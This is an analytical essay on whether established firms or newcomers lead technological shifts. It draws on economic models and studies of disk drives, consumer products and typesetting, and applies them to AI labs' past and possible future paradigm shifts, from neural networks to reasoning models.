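In disk drives, economic incentives seem to have mattered much more. Mitsuru Igami used yearly industry reports to track manufacturers through five generations of drives. About half of the incumbents never adopted the next size, and the rest adopted it about two years later than entrants. His main analysis covers the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so a firm selling the new drive risked losing sales of its old one.

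*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013), a draft, sets out his method. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. From these estimates he worked out production costs, and then the profit a firm would make with any given number of competitors. He then modelled the industry as a game in which each player takes its rivals' likely moves into account. Each year, a firm that makes only old drives can leave, carry on or pay a one-off cost to add the new drive, and a potential entrant can pay to enter or give up. Finally, Igami searched for the one-off costs that best explained what the firms had done.

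He could then use the model to simulate the industry's history with one motive removed. He measured how far incumbents lagged as the average difference, in percentage points, between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive.

| Version of the industry | Lag (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Estimated model, with every motive present | 10.32 |
| No cannibalization: each incumbent becomes two independent firms, one for each size of drive | 5.27 |
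| No preemption: firms ignore their effect on rivals' decisions | 16.45 |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same cost to adopt | 51.73 |

Removing cannibalization roughly halved the lag. In the published version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), cannibalization accounts for at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants. Incumbents also had a strong motive to get ahead of rivals, and would have been even slower without it. So the same industry showed both the motive to delay that Arrow described and the motive to move first that Gilbert and Newbery described.

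The incumbents also seem to have had a cost advantage. Igami estimated their cost of adopting the new drive at 1.99 in the model's units, against 4.60 for entrants. But the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up a business, and a firm leaving the market could sell what it had for 4.00. Igami suggests that the remaining 0.60 may be closer to the entrants' cost of innovation itself. If so, entrants were better at the innovation, and incumbents had lower total costs only because they already had a business.

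Waiting was also risky for incumbents. In Igami's estimates, the yearly chance that an incumbent would adopt the new drive rose to a peak of 37% and then fell to 1%. By then, about a dozen companies were already making the drive, and adopting it was no longer worth the cost.

Igami's assumptions largely rule out the failures Henderson found. He treats all drives of the same size as identical apart from their storage capacity, so a firm that adopted the new drive and built it badly would look like any other adopter. The firms in his model also correctly foresee how demand and costs will develop. He takes the idea of the 3.5-inch drive as given, because the industry had a widely shared plan for future sizes. His estimate therefore explains why firms delayed making a product that the industry already expected, whereas AI has no such agreed plan for its next paradigm.

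If cannibalization was the problem, an incumbent could avoid it by setting up a separate company inside itself, much as Igami did in his simulation. In *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson ask why dominant firms don't do this. They use the histories of IBM and Microsoft to argue that running an old and a new business within one firm can cost more than running them separately. At an AI lab, the most likely source of conflict between the two businesses is computing power, since an internal start-up would compete with the main business for chips.

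### Applying the models to AI labs

The leading labs are very different from Arrow's monopolist. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly "more nearly competitive than monopolistic" if newcomers could end it with their own inventions. The three leading labs have near-equal models, so none of them has even a temporary monopoly. If Anthropic held back a better method to protect sales of Claude, OpenAI and Google might soon take those sales anyway.

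Suppose instead that three labs earn 20 each, and a new method would give the first lab to use it 70 and leave the others with 5. A lab that expects nobody else to find the method gains 50 by finding it. A lab that is sure a rival will find it gains 65, and a newcomer in the same position gains 70. The replacement effect remains but is much smaller than the original 100.

Close competition weakens the case for preemption too. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent pays to keep a newcomer out and gets the whole benefit. With three labs, the other two would share in the benefit without paying, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Gilbert cites John Vickers's result that a newcomer will outbid an incumbent for an invention when incumbents compete with one another and the invention cuts costs only slightly. But Gilbert also cites Jan Boone's finding that when firms compete aggressively,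 the most efficient one values a new process most. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle which of several similar labs should push hardest.

A firm that has fallen behind may have a particular reason to look for a new paradigm. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole show that a follower drops out of a race unless it has some prospect of jumping ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A small lab with little hope of overtaking OpenAI at pretraining might therefore leave that race and put its money into a method where OpenAI's experience counts for less.

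The replacement effect depends on profit, so a lab that spends most of its revenue on developing its next model has little to protect. Fast revenue growth can still raise the profit that the lab expects from its current method in later years, which gives it more to lose. But that profit is small compared with what most people in the field think a much more capable system would be worth, and the example with a prize of 1,000 suggests that cannibalization would then hardly matter.

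The labs can also use a new model in an existing product. A maker of 5.25-inch drives had to sell its customers a different drive, but a ChatGPT subscriber keeps the same account and pays the same fee when OpenAI changes the model, so the new model need not take sales from the old one. Keeping both may even be profitable. *Product Innovation Incentives* presents a model in which a monopolist gains more from a new product than a newcomer would, if the new product is better than the old one. Gilbert's explanation for such results is that a firm with two products can charge more to the customers who value the better one.

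Cannibalization would be a bigger problem if the new method didn't fit the old business. A method that needed little computing power, for example, would reduce the value of the data centres that the leading labs have paid for or agreed to rent, and make it easier for others to offer a cheap alternative to their subscriptions. A monopolist might try to delay such a method, but a lab with two close rivals would gain little by delaying, because its data centres would lose value whoever introduced it.

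### Where the models fall short

Of the three models, Reinganum's fits the leading labs best. More spending can't guarantee the discovery of a new paradigm, many companies are looking, and the winner might take a large part of the market. In her model, the incumbent has less incentive to invest than each challenger, but the difference should be small for labs with so little monopoly profit to lose. Gilbert's arithmetic is probably a bigger concern, since one well-funded lab among many challengers can easily miss the discovery without having held back.

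All three models assume that firms know what the invention is and what it would earn them, so no firm can fail to recognize its value. They also assume that incumbents and newcomers use their spending equally well, which was not true of the firms Henderson studied.

The models also assume that the winner gets an exclusive patent. Arrow doubted that the law could protect information so well, because using an idea reveals part of it and employees take it with them to other firms. AI methods spread in both ways. A lab that arrives late may therefore be able to copy a method, as Google did when it caught up with OpenAI, but each lab also has less reason to fund a discovery that others will soon share. Arrow pointed out that ideas are also hard to buy, because a buyer can't judge an idea's value until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. A leading lab that wanted another company's idea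 would probably have to buy the company or hire its researchers.

These models also leave out limits on computing power. They assume a firm can fund any project that will pay for itself. An AI lab might turn down a new method worth 30 because the same chips would earn 40 improving its current models. It would make that choice even if it had no existing sales to lose.

The reason for a lab's delay affects what it will do when a rival succeeds. If the lab held back because it had little to gain, its incentive will rise sharply once the rival's method looks likely to work. In the first table, the incumbent's incentive rises from 30 to as much as 130. The lab may then spend heavily and hurry, which is a bad way to introduce a system whose risks nobody understands yet. If the lab lacks the skill to build the new system, extra money will help much less, and the rival may stay ahead for longer.

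Economists' models also tend to leave out researchers' ability to resign. Gilbert describes a study by Paul Gompers, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein, who traced the careers of founders and senior managers at several hundred companies that raised venture capital between 1986 and 1999. Seventy of these companies had managers who had worked at IBM, and 60 had managers from AT&T. Established companies lost more people to start-ups when their own growth slowed, probably because they could no longer offer large enough rewards to keep them. Researchers have left the leading AI labs to found new ones during a boom, when fast growth should have made them easy to keep, which suggests that money is only part of the explanation.

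## How often established firms lose: counts across many industries

To find out how often established firms miss a new technology, researchers need a list of new technologies chosen without regard to who won. The few studies that come close to this find that established firms do better than the histories of Kasper and Polaroid suggest. In one large sample, established firms introduced about half of all radical innovations, and about three-quarters of those since the Second World War. But the figures depend heavily on definitions, and the broadest counts leave out the kind of change that Henderson and Clark thought most dangerous to established firms.

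### Who introduces the new technology

In 1986 the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson compared the cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. They looked for advances so large that no improvement to the older technology could keep it competitive, and examined how each one affected established firms' skills. Competence-enhancing advances build on what those firms already know, while competence-destroying advances require new skills and knowledge. According to the Open University's *Technology, innovation and management*, they proposed that this distinction explains why firms differ in their capacity to innovate. Existing firms tended to introduce the competence-enhancing advances, and new firms the competence-destroying ones.

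Three industries are a small sample. Researchers can also see much more easily afterwards which skills a change destroyed. If they call a change competence-destroying partly because established firms handled it badly, their result is true by definition.

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, objected that most of the evidence against incumbents came from case studies of specialised products. The few studies of several products, including Tushman and Anderson's, had picked their examples for convenience. Chandy and Tellis instead started with the 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994, and listed 93 significant innovations in them since 1850. Three experts scored each innovation from 1 to 9 on how much its core technology differed from the previous generation's, and on how much more it offered customers. Innovations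 that averaged at least 5 on both scales counted as radical. Reliable records existed for 64 of the 93, and 53 of those were radical.

Chandy and Tellis called a firm an incumbent if it made or sold the previous generation of product when the new one first went on sale. The numbers of innovations before and after the war in the first row below are calculated from their percentages.

| | Before the Second World War | After it | Whole period |
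|---|---|---|---|
| Radical innovations | 30 | 23 | 53 |
| Introduced by incumbents | 27% | 74% | 47% |
| Introduced by firms with more than 2,500 employees | 17% | 74% | 42% |

The reversal is striking, but the 74% is only 17 of 23 innovations. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from just over half to nearly 90%.

Chandy and Tellis suggest two reasons for the change, though they had no precise measures of either. Large companies had split into semi-independent divisions, some of which had no stake in the old product. Seiko's quartz watch of 1969, for example, came out of a contest between two of its divisions. Some companies also ran serious laboratories. General Electric, which dominated incandescent lamps, was the first to sell fluorescent ones. Even RCA, which saw little point in the transistor radio, was first with electronic colour television in 1954.

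These figures don't give the odds for any particular incumbent. Quartz watches count as a success for incumbents because Seiko and Hamilton were established watchmakers, but the dominant Swiss watchmaker, SSIH, came late to quartz and lost much of its position. Dry copying also counts as a success for incumbents under Chandy and Tellis's definition, because Haloid, which took a licence and later renamed itself Xerox, was already a medium-sized maker of photographic copiers. Haloid's managers read about the technology in a bulletin that Kodak published, but Kodak and other large incumbents turned down a licence.

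Their sample also includes only products that succeeded, and they recorded who sold each one first, not who made money from it.

### Who ends up in the lead

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) looked at what happened to technologies after launch. It covered all 36 technologies ever sold in seven markets, including electric lighting, computer memory and painkillers. It counted each distinct scientific principle as one technology, so fluorescent and LED lighting are separate technologies, but improved versions of the fluorescent tube are not.

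Their "firm disruption" occurs when a company using a new technology overtakes the largest company using the leading one. This happened with eight of the 36. Another twelve outperformed the dominant technology on the market's main measure, such as screen resolution, but did not lead to firm disruption. The other sixteen did neither.

Incumbents caused five of the eight firm disruptions and entrants caused three. Incumbents had launched 17 of the technologies and entrants 19, so 29% of incumbents' technologies led to a disruption, compared with 16% of entrants'. The gap remained after Sood and Tellis controlled for price, firm size and order of arrival. Only two of the eight disruptions came from entrants whose technology looked inferior at first, the kind Christensen had warned about most. Entrants launched slightly less than half of such technologies. Technologies that were cheaper than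 the dominant one at launch were more likely to unseat the leader, so price was a better warning sign than initial inferiority.

Eight disruptions is a small sample, and it is not obvious whether to count them per technology or per market. Sood and Tellis found eight among 36 technologies, but they also found an average of about one per market, in seven markets followed for between 53 and 127 years. Leaders look safer by the first count than by the second. Incumbents caused five of the eight disruptions, and in those the leader lost to another established firm. If OpenAI lost its place to Google in this way, it would be a disaster for OpenAI but would leave the strongest models at a company that regulators already watch.

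The firm that launched a new technology did not always end up leading the market either. A small company called Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung became the market leader with them. Sood and Tellis found no case in which an incumbent had bought a new technology before it unseated the leader, so incumbents in these markets don't seem to have survived by buying challengers early.

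Nearly every firm can be counted in the disk drive industry, where Christensen began. *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (King and Tucci, 2002) used data on 174 organisations that made hard drives between 1976 and 1995. It found that firms that had sold more old drives were more likely to move to the next size. A firm whose sales experience was one standard deviation above average had about 86% higher odds of entering the next market in a given year. This is the opposite of what we would expect if success with existing customers blinded managers.

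They also estimated how entering the 5.25-inch market affected firms' sales. A typical firm that entered sold about 87,000 units afterwards, compared with an estimated 6,000 if it had stayed out. A typical firm that stayed out sold about 3,000, compared with an estimated 18,000 if it had entered. Some of the firms that stayed out probably missed an opportunity, although the estimate ignores the cost of entry and the effect of more competitors. Eight of the ten largest manufacturers in 1995 had started with an earlier drive size.

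This is mostly compatible with Igami's finding that incumbents adopted new drives more slowly than entrants, and with the record of mass failure among disk-drive firms. King and Tucci compared experienced manufacturers with less experienced ones, so the old firms as a group could have been slower than start-ups even if the most experienced among them moved fastest. Also, a firm that arrived in 1980 is an entrant in a count that starts with the firms of 1976, but an incumbent by the time of the next drive size. King and Tucci suggest that drives changed too often for bad habits to become fixed. That can't be a general rule, because frequent change did not protect the leaders in photolithography.

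### Christensen's own examples

Christensen replied that such statistics were too blunt and that detailed histories would support him. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested this claim in a 2015 article in MIT Sloan Management Review. They listed the 77 examples in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, and questioned about 80 experts, each on one or more cases. According to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017), more than half were academics, and others had written histories of the industries or worked in them. The interviewers didn't mention Christensen's theory until the end, and when experts on the same case disagreed, the researchers resolved the disagreement in the theory's favor.

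In 48 of the 77 cases (62%), established firms "floundered", meaning they lost a substantial share of the market. In 30 cases the experts doubted that those firms could have responded at all. Post offices, for instance, controlled neither their labour practices nor their prices, and had none of the skills needed to beat AOL at email. Only seven cases fitted all four parts of the theory.

The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), remarks that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. That is a fair objection to the figure of seven. The part of the theory that failed most often was the claim that incumbents' products had outgrown what customers needed. It held in only 17 cases, but a firm can lose its market even when it is false. The objection matters much less for the 62%, which depends only on who lost market share. The cases come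 from books about the failure of great firms, so 62% is probably closer to an upper limit than to an average.

King and Baatartogtokh found a simpler explanation for many of the losses. In at least 30% of the cases, new infrastructure or a changing population had created an opportunity that many firms rushed to pursue, established ones as readily as the rest. After World War II, for example, new highways across the United States attracted hundreds of restaurant chains. Older chains such as Howard Johnson's survived, but there were so many newcomers that a few of them, including McDonald's, were likely to find the best business model. The number of competitors matters in the same way in Gilbert's patent race.

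### Why some incumbents survive

Complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention itself, can save an incumbent whose engineering has fallen behind. In 1997 Mary Tripsas published a history of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990. The technology changed several times in ways that made the established manufacturers' skills obsolete, and their first attempts at the new machines were often worse than the newcomers'. But printers wanted to keep using the typefaces they knew. The established firms owned large libraries of them, and a newcomer needed more time to build a comparable library than to build a better machine.

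An asset helps only if it keeps its value under the new technology. Borders, the American bookseller, gained its advantage from very large shops. When Amazon took some of its customers, Borders could no longer cover the fixed costs of those shops, and its best asset became a burden. Online selling also made large central warehouses more valuable. Whether a company's data centres would keep their value, as typefaces did, or lose it, as Borders' shops did, depends on how much computing power the new method needs.

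Experience in a related business can also help a firm in a new one. Allen B. DuMont Laboratories was the first to sell an electronic television, in 1939, but radio manufacturers later dominated the American industry. Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons showed in 2000 that radio firms, especially the larger and more experienced ones, were more likely to enter television and survived longer there. Bayus and Agarwal (2007) describe a wider line of research in which firms with relevant experience and early entrants have the lowest costs. However, television did not make radio obsolete, so this was an easier change than one that wipes out a firm's old product.

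Drug companies have often survived by working with the firms that might have replaced them. A biotechnology start-up can discover a promising drug, but it rarely has the money and staff to run large clinical trials, win approval and sell the drug to doctors around the world. Large drug companies have both, and many routinely cooperate with start-ups.

Established firms can keep their market share while falling behind in research. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two breakthroughs in cancer drug discovery. It builds on earlier findings that incumbents do worse research than entrants after a change that makes their existing skills obsolete, even when complementary assets protect their market share. The paper adds that incumbents' research performance depends on both how many of their old skills become obsolete and whether they can get access to the new ones.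 Similarly, an AI lab could keep its customers while another company had the more capable system for months or years.

Chandy (2002) found that dominant firms pursue a new technology more aggressively when they expect it to make the old one obsolete than when they expect it to improve the old one. The study advises managers at dominant firms to motivate their colleagues by stressing the threat of obsolescence, and suggests that smaller rivals avoid mentioning that threat in public, since doing so could prompt a well-funded competitor to act.

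A company can also survive without winning the new market. Kodak once sold 28% of the digital cameras in North America and still went bankrupt. Fujifilm survived by making some digital cameras and also using its knowledge of chemicals and thin films to make coatings for flat-panel displays. King puts its business at $21 billion, about 5% of it from digital cameras. Fujifilm succeeded as a company, but it isn't an example of an incumbent keeping its lead through a change of technology.

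### What counts as radical, and who counts as an incumbent

Chandy and Tellis counted only innovations that used a substantially different core technology. A portable fan has the same motor and blade technology as a ceiling fan, so it would score low on that scale. Sood and Tellis tracked only new scientific principles, leaving out architectural innovations and component improvements because there were hundreds of them. All five generations of photolithography machine printed with light, so Sood and Tellis would probably have counted them as one technology and recorded no disruption, even though the industry changed leaders four times.

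So the reassuring results of both studies apply to new scientific principles, not to new arrangements of familiar parts. If the next AI paradigm is a brain-like learning algorithm, their figures are a reasonable starting point. If it combines known methods so that a model learns while in use, their figures are much less relevant. The photolithography record is a closer match in that case, although it covers only one industry.

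The answer can depend just as much on which firms count as incumbents. Chandy and Tellis included any firm that sold the previous product, however small its share, as did Sood and Tellis. By that rule, if a minor developer of language models found the next paradigm, it would count as a win for incumbents even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all missed it. Market leaders alone have a worse record than the averages suggest, with SSIH and Kodak among those that lost. King and Tucci found no significant evidence that the top five drive makers were slower to enter new markets, but five firms at each change are too few to settle the matter.

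Much of this evidence is also old. The innovations Chandy and Tellis studied end in 1998, King and Tucci's data end in 1995, and the tests King cites in his essay, which he updated in May 2026, all date from 2015 or earlier. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, J.P. Eggers describes research with Aseem Kaul that agrees with the older counts. The research found that established firms were more likely than smaller ones to pursue new technologies, and more likely to succeed.

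### Conditions that favour each side

An average across lamps, watches and disk drives is a weak guide to any single industry. The circumstances in which incumbents won or lost are a better guide, because observers can check for them before the outcome is known.

| Condition | Favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The new technology uses skills that established firms already have | Incumbent | Tushman and Anderson; Klepper and Simons |
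| It requires skills they lack and can't hire or borrow | Entrant | Tushman and Anderson; *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* |
| Familiar parts work together in a new way | Entrant | Henderson and Clark |
| Customers still need something that only the established firm owns | Incumbent | Tripsas |
| Established firms expect the old technology to become obsolete | Incumbent | Chandy |
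| Old investments or contracts become a burden | Entrant | King and Baatartogtokh |
| Many newcomers try different approaches at once | Entrant | King and Baatartogtokh |

Several of these conditions can hold at once and favor opposite outcomes. The typesetting firms lacked the new skills but owned the typefaces, and the typefaces mattered more. None of the studies shows how to weigh one condition against another in advance.

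## Who saw AI's earlier shifts coming, and who did not

AI researchers have changed their methods several times, and those shifts are more relevant to the present question than the histories of typesetting or disk drives. In several of them, doubters gave their reasons before the outcome was known. Google was involved in almost all of them, sometimes first and sometimes late.

To compare the cases, this section measures how long established organisations took to catch up. The period starts when someone first publishes a result, or releases a product, that shows a new method ahead of what the field was using. It ends when an organisation that already had a strong position in the field publishes something about level with the pioneer's best public system on that date. If the new thing is a product, only a product that outsiders can use counts as catching up. The measure ignores profit and numbers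 of users.

### Neural networks against hand-written rules

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book of proofs about what such networks cannot do. The simplest example is "one or the other, but not both". Suppose each of the two inputs is 0 or 1, the weights are a and b, and the threshold is t. The network must output no when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must output yes when only one input is 1, so a and b each exceed t. But then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the network wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1.

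By 1971, according to Transformer, researchers had largely turned to writing rules by hand. One group asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words.

Minsky and Papert's proof does not apply to networks with more layers, and by the late 1980s researchers had a practical way to train them. They still lacked the data and computing power to make large ones useful. The people who gave up on neural networks around 1970 were wrong about the long run, but a laboratory that had kept working on them would have had little to show for it for decades. Early investment in X-ray lithography also brought little return. In the neural network case, nobody had a working system for others to match, so we can't measure how long it would have taken them to catch up.

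### Speech and vision

In December 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, showed that a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers, beat the standard methods on a small test of recognising speech sounds. Speech groups had spent about thirty years refining a different kind of statistical model, so a small test was a poor reason to abandon it. Microsoft nonetheless brought the Toronto students in to work with its own speech researchers. In August 2011, about 20 months after the Toronto result, a Microsoft team reported that a deep network had cut the error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Google put the method into Android phones the following year. No sizeable speech group lost its place because it had doubted the method.

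Earlier speech start-ups had found established firms harder to convince. *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies* (Marx, Gans and Hsu, 2014) describes established firms as wary of working with a start-up whose technology performs worse at first, even if it may improve quickly. Such start-ups entered the market on their own and made deals with the established firms later.

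Image recognition changed in October 2012, at an annual contest called ImageNet, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. A program makes an error if the right category is missing from its five best guesses. AlexNet, a deep neural network by Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. It ran on two graphics cards of a kind sold to gamers. Most vision researchers had been designing features by hand, such as edges and corners, for programs to look for. They thought neural networks needed too much data and computing power and gave too little insight.

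Large companies reacted within weeks. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind, then a young start-up, bid for the tiny company that the three Toronto researchers had set up. Google won at $44 million. It already had a neural network project, led by the engineer Jeff Dean. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin recalls in a Stanford talk, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), that he let Dean do whatever he wanted and was only mildly impressed to hear that Dean's software could tell cats from dogs. Google was early to deep learning because it hired strong researchers and left them alone, and Brin, who was nominally in charge of the project, didn't need to see its importance.

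The academic leaders took longer. A group at Oxford came third in the 2012 contest with the older approach. It came second 23 months later, in September 2014, after adopting the published deep network method. Its error rate was 7.3%, against Google's 6.7%.

*Coopting Disruption* (2024) gives a general account of purchases like Google's. It notes that in twenty years no company has used a new technology to threaten Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Facebook. It argues that an overlooked reason is that these companies look out for potentially disruptive technologies, use their money to influence the start-ups developing them, and ration the resources the start-ups need. The Toronto purchase fits this account well. OpenAI is an awkward example, because it took Microsoft's money and computing power and then became a serious problem for Google.

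### Scaling the transformer

Google published the transformer in June 2017, and any company could use it. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on the design a year later. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, reported that the loss of such a model falls smoothly as the model grows. With N for the number of parameters, and with enough training text,

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Ten times as many parameters therefore multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a fall of 16%. The improvement was small for so many extra parameters but predictable, so OpenAI could estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and could often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

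The sceptics' arguments were more serious than they look now. In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 short stories about everyday situations to complete. It produced fluent nonsense, and they concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared trying to build intelligent machines by making language models ever larger to trying to reach the moon with a high-altitude aeroplane. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the excitement about GPT-3 was overdone.

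The sceptics noticed GPT-3, but they looked at its mistakes and judged that larger models would keep making them. Later models stopped making most of those mistakes, so the sceptics were wrong about what scaling would do over the next five years. LeCun's broader claim, that scaling language models won't by itself reach human-level AI, is still in dispute, and he repeated it before he left Meta in 2025.

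A rival approach distracted Google from the transformer, which had less backing. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was best known for agents that learned by trial and error. In 2017 its AlphaZero learned to beat specialised programs at several board games without studying human games. Brin says that Google "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously and not giving it enough computing power, while OpenAI pursued the idea with help from former Google employees such as Sutskever.

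In research, though, Google caught up with OpenAI before ChatGPT existed. In December 2021, 18 months after GPT-3, DeepMind described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that set new records on most of the 152 tasks its developers tried. Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain, followed in April 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Google had also announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021.

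### ChatGPT and Google's two years behind

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a Google staff meeting two weeks later, an employee asked whether keeping LaMDA from the public had been a missed opportunity. According to Entrepreneur, Dean answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. 9to5Google (2022) adds that Dean thought the conversational format met a real need but worried about accuracy, because the models make things up when they are unsure. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, expected 2023 to be a turning point. By February, Fortune (2023) was reporting on a memo in which Google told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.

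Unlike Kasper, which called Canon's machine a copy, Dean had seen what the new technology was good for, and his colleagues had built a version of it. Google held its system back because a wrong answer would harm it more than it would harm OpenAI. He was soon proved right. In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot, Bard, with an example that contained a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. An incumbent may be sensible to wait in order to protect its reputation, a reason the economic models leave out.

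When Google caught up depends on how strictly one defines catching up. In February 2024 it released Gemini Ultra and reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most tests, though on a well-known test of general knowledge it won only when allowed to answer each question many times and choose among its answers. In March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place by a clear margin on a public site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. The lag is 14 months by the first date and 28 by the second.

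Money and organisation account for much of Google's recovery. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to get back Noam Shazeer, a transformer co-author who had left to found a chatbot company, according to Jucan's *Geniul în AI pentru care Google a plătit 2,7 miliarde de dolari* (2026). The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *25 years at Google* introduces him and Dean as two of the leaders of the Gemini project. Shazeer has since gone to OpenAI. Brin came out of retirement and by 2023 was in the office three or four days a week, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*. His influence reportedly comes partly from his ability to get resources past the bureaucracy of a company with 200,000 staff. Big Technology credits Pichai's reorganisation and the tone he took after embarrassing errors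 in 2024, when a Google product recommended eating rocks.

Brin puts more weight on the chips and data centres Google already had. It had begun designing its own AI chips about a decade earlier, and few companies had data centres as large. These are what the earlier case studies call complementary assets, and they kept their value because the new method needed enormous amounts of computing. Distribution also helped. Google said in May 2026 that 900 million people regularly used Gemini, more than double the number a year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

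OpenAI may also have wasted its lead. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Jerry Tworek, who worked at OpenAI from 2019 and has since left, says the company made mistakes and moved too slowly, though he also credits Google with many good decisions. He is vague about what went wrong. If he is right, Google would have taken longer to catch up with a better-run pioneer.

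### Besiroglu's comparison

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has suggested that research on incumbents helps to explain why OpenAI got ahead of Google, though he called the idea speculative. The labs of Google, Meta and Microsoft had long been among the most important in AI, yet newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere led in turning language models into products. He compared this with what happened to Xerox and RCA.

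Besiroglu drew on Christensen's point about existing customers and on Reinganum's model. He added that new products often have thinner margins, and that skills that brought past success can become rigid habits. He also noted that the usual advice to incumbents, to set up independent units for disruptive ideas, fit Google poorly, because its AI laboratories already had a good deal of independence and it hadn't been enough.

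An obvious possible reason for Google's caution is that it was protecting search, since a chatbot's answer competes with a page of links and advertisements. Dean and Brin both gave errors as the reason, but executives would be unlikely to tell a staff meeting that they were guarding advertising revenue, so their silence on it proves little. If Google was protecting search, it overestimated the danger. By the third quarter of 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million users, yet Google's search revenue was still up 15%, at $56.56 billion, according to Big Technology. Habit better explains why DeepMind stayed loyal to reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, and that approach later proved useful as the last stage of training language models.

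The obvious objection to comparing Google with Xerox and Kodak is that Google recovered and they did not. On September 30, Google's new model scored 53 points on Artificial Analysis' index of intelligence tests, the same as GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later a stronger version, available only to selected users, scored 59 and took first place (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

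I don't think Google's recovery refutes Besiroglu, who was explaining which companies moved first, but it does limit what his argument can predict. A company can behave as the literature describes, lose two years, and still recover if its assets suit the new method. Of the three established companies he named, only Google has recovered. Meta and Microsoft are not among the top three developers, and Google now shares the lead with OpenAI, which was eighteen months old when the transformer appeared, and Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

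Google has also fallen behind since, without a paradigm shift to explain it. In December 2025 it was doing so well that Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025). Google then released no new top-range model for more than seven months. When Argon arrived, the previous flagship scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, 23 points below Argon. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* said the company had fallen behind both rivals, though Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) warns that public opinion about who leads swings with the latest impressive release. A leading lab can therefore lose roughly seven months through ordinary scheduling, so a lag of that size after a real shift wouldn't be evidence that the lab had misread anything.

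### Reasoning models

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, meaning a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to make that reasoning useful, and its scores rose as it spent longer on a question. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

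Part of the idea came from Google again. In January 2022 its researchers showed that a language model does better on problems with several steps if its prompt contains worked examples. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems in steps. Tworek helped develop this approach, and The Decoder reports that he first expected more of this training to lead straight to artificial general intelligence. He now thinks that continual learning is needed too. So the people who develop a method can overrate it, which the usual account of incumbents overlooking new methods leaves out.

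The doubts about o1 were mostly about its cost, its slowness and whether its working counted as reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full working and didn't publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still caught up. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper. R1 scored 79.8% on the same kind of mathematics exam, against 79.2% for the full version of o1, and the two had similar scores on programming problems.

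DeepSeek's paper also set out the training steps. The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it problems whose answers software could check. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its working in the required format, without showing it examples of good reasoning. During training, its chains of working grew longer and its score on the exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. Because its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, the researchers made R1 with extra training stages, beginning with a small set of readable examples. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek owed some of its speed to OpenAI's work.

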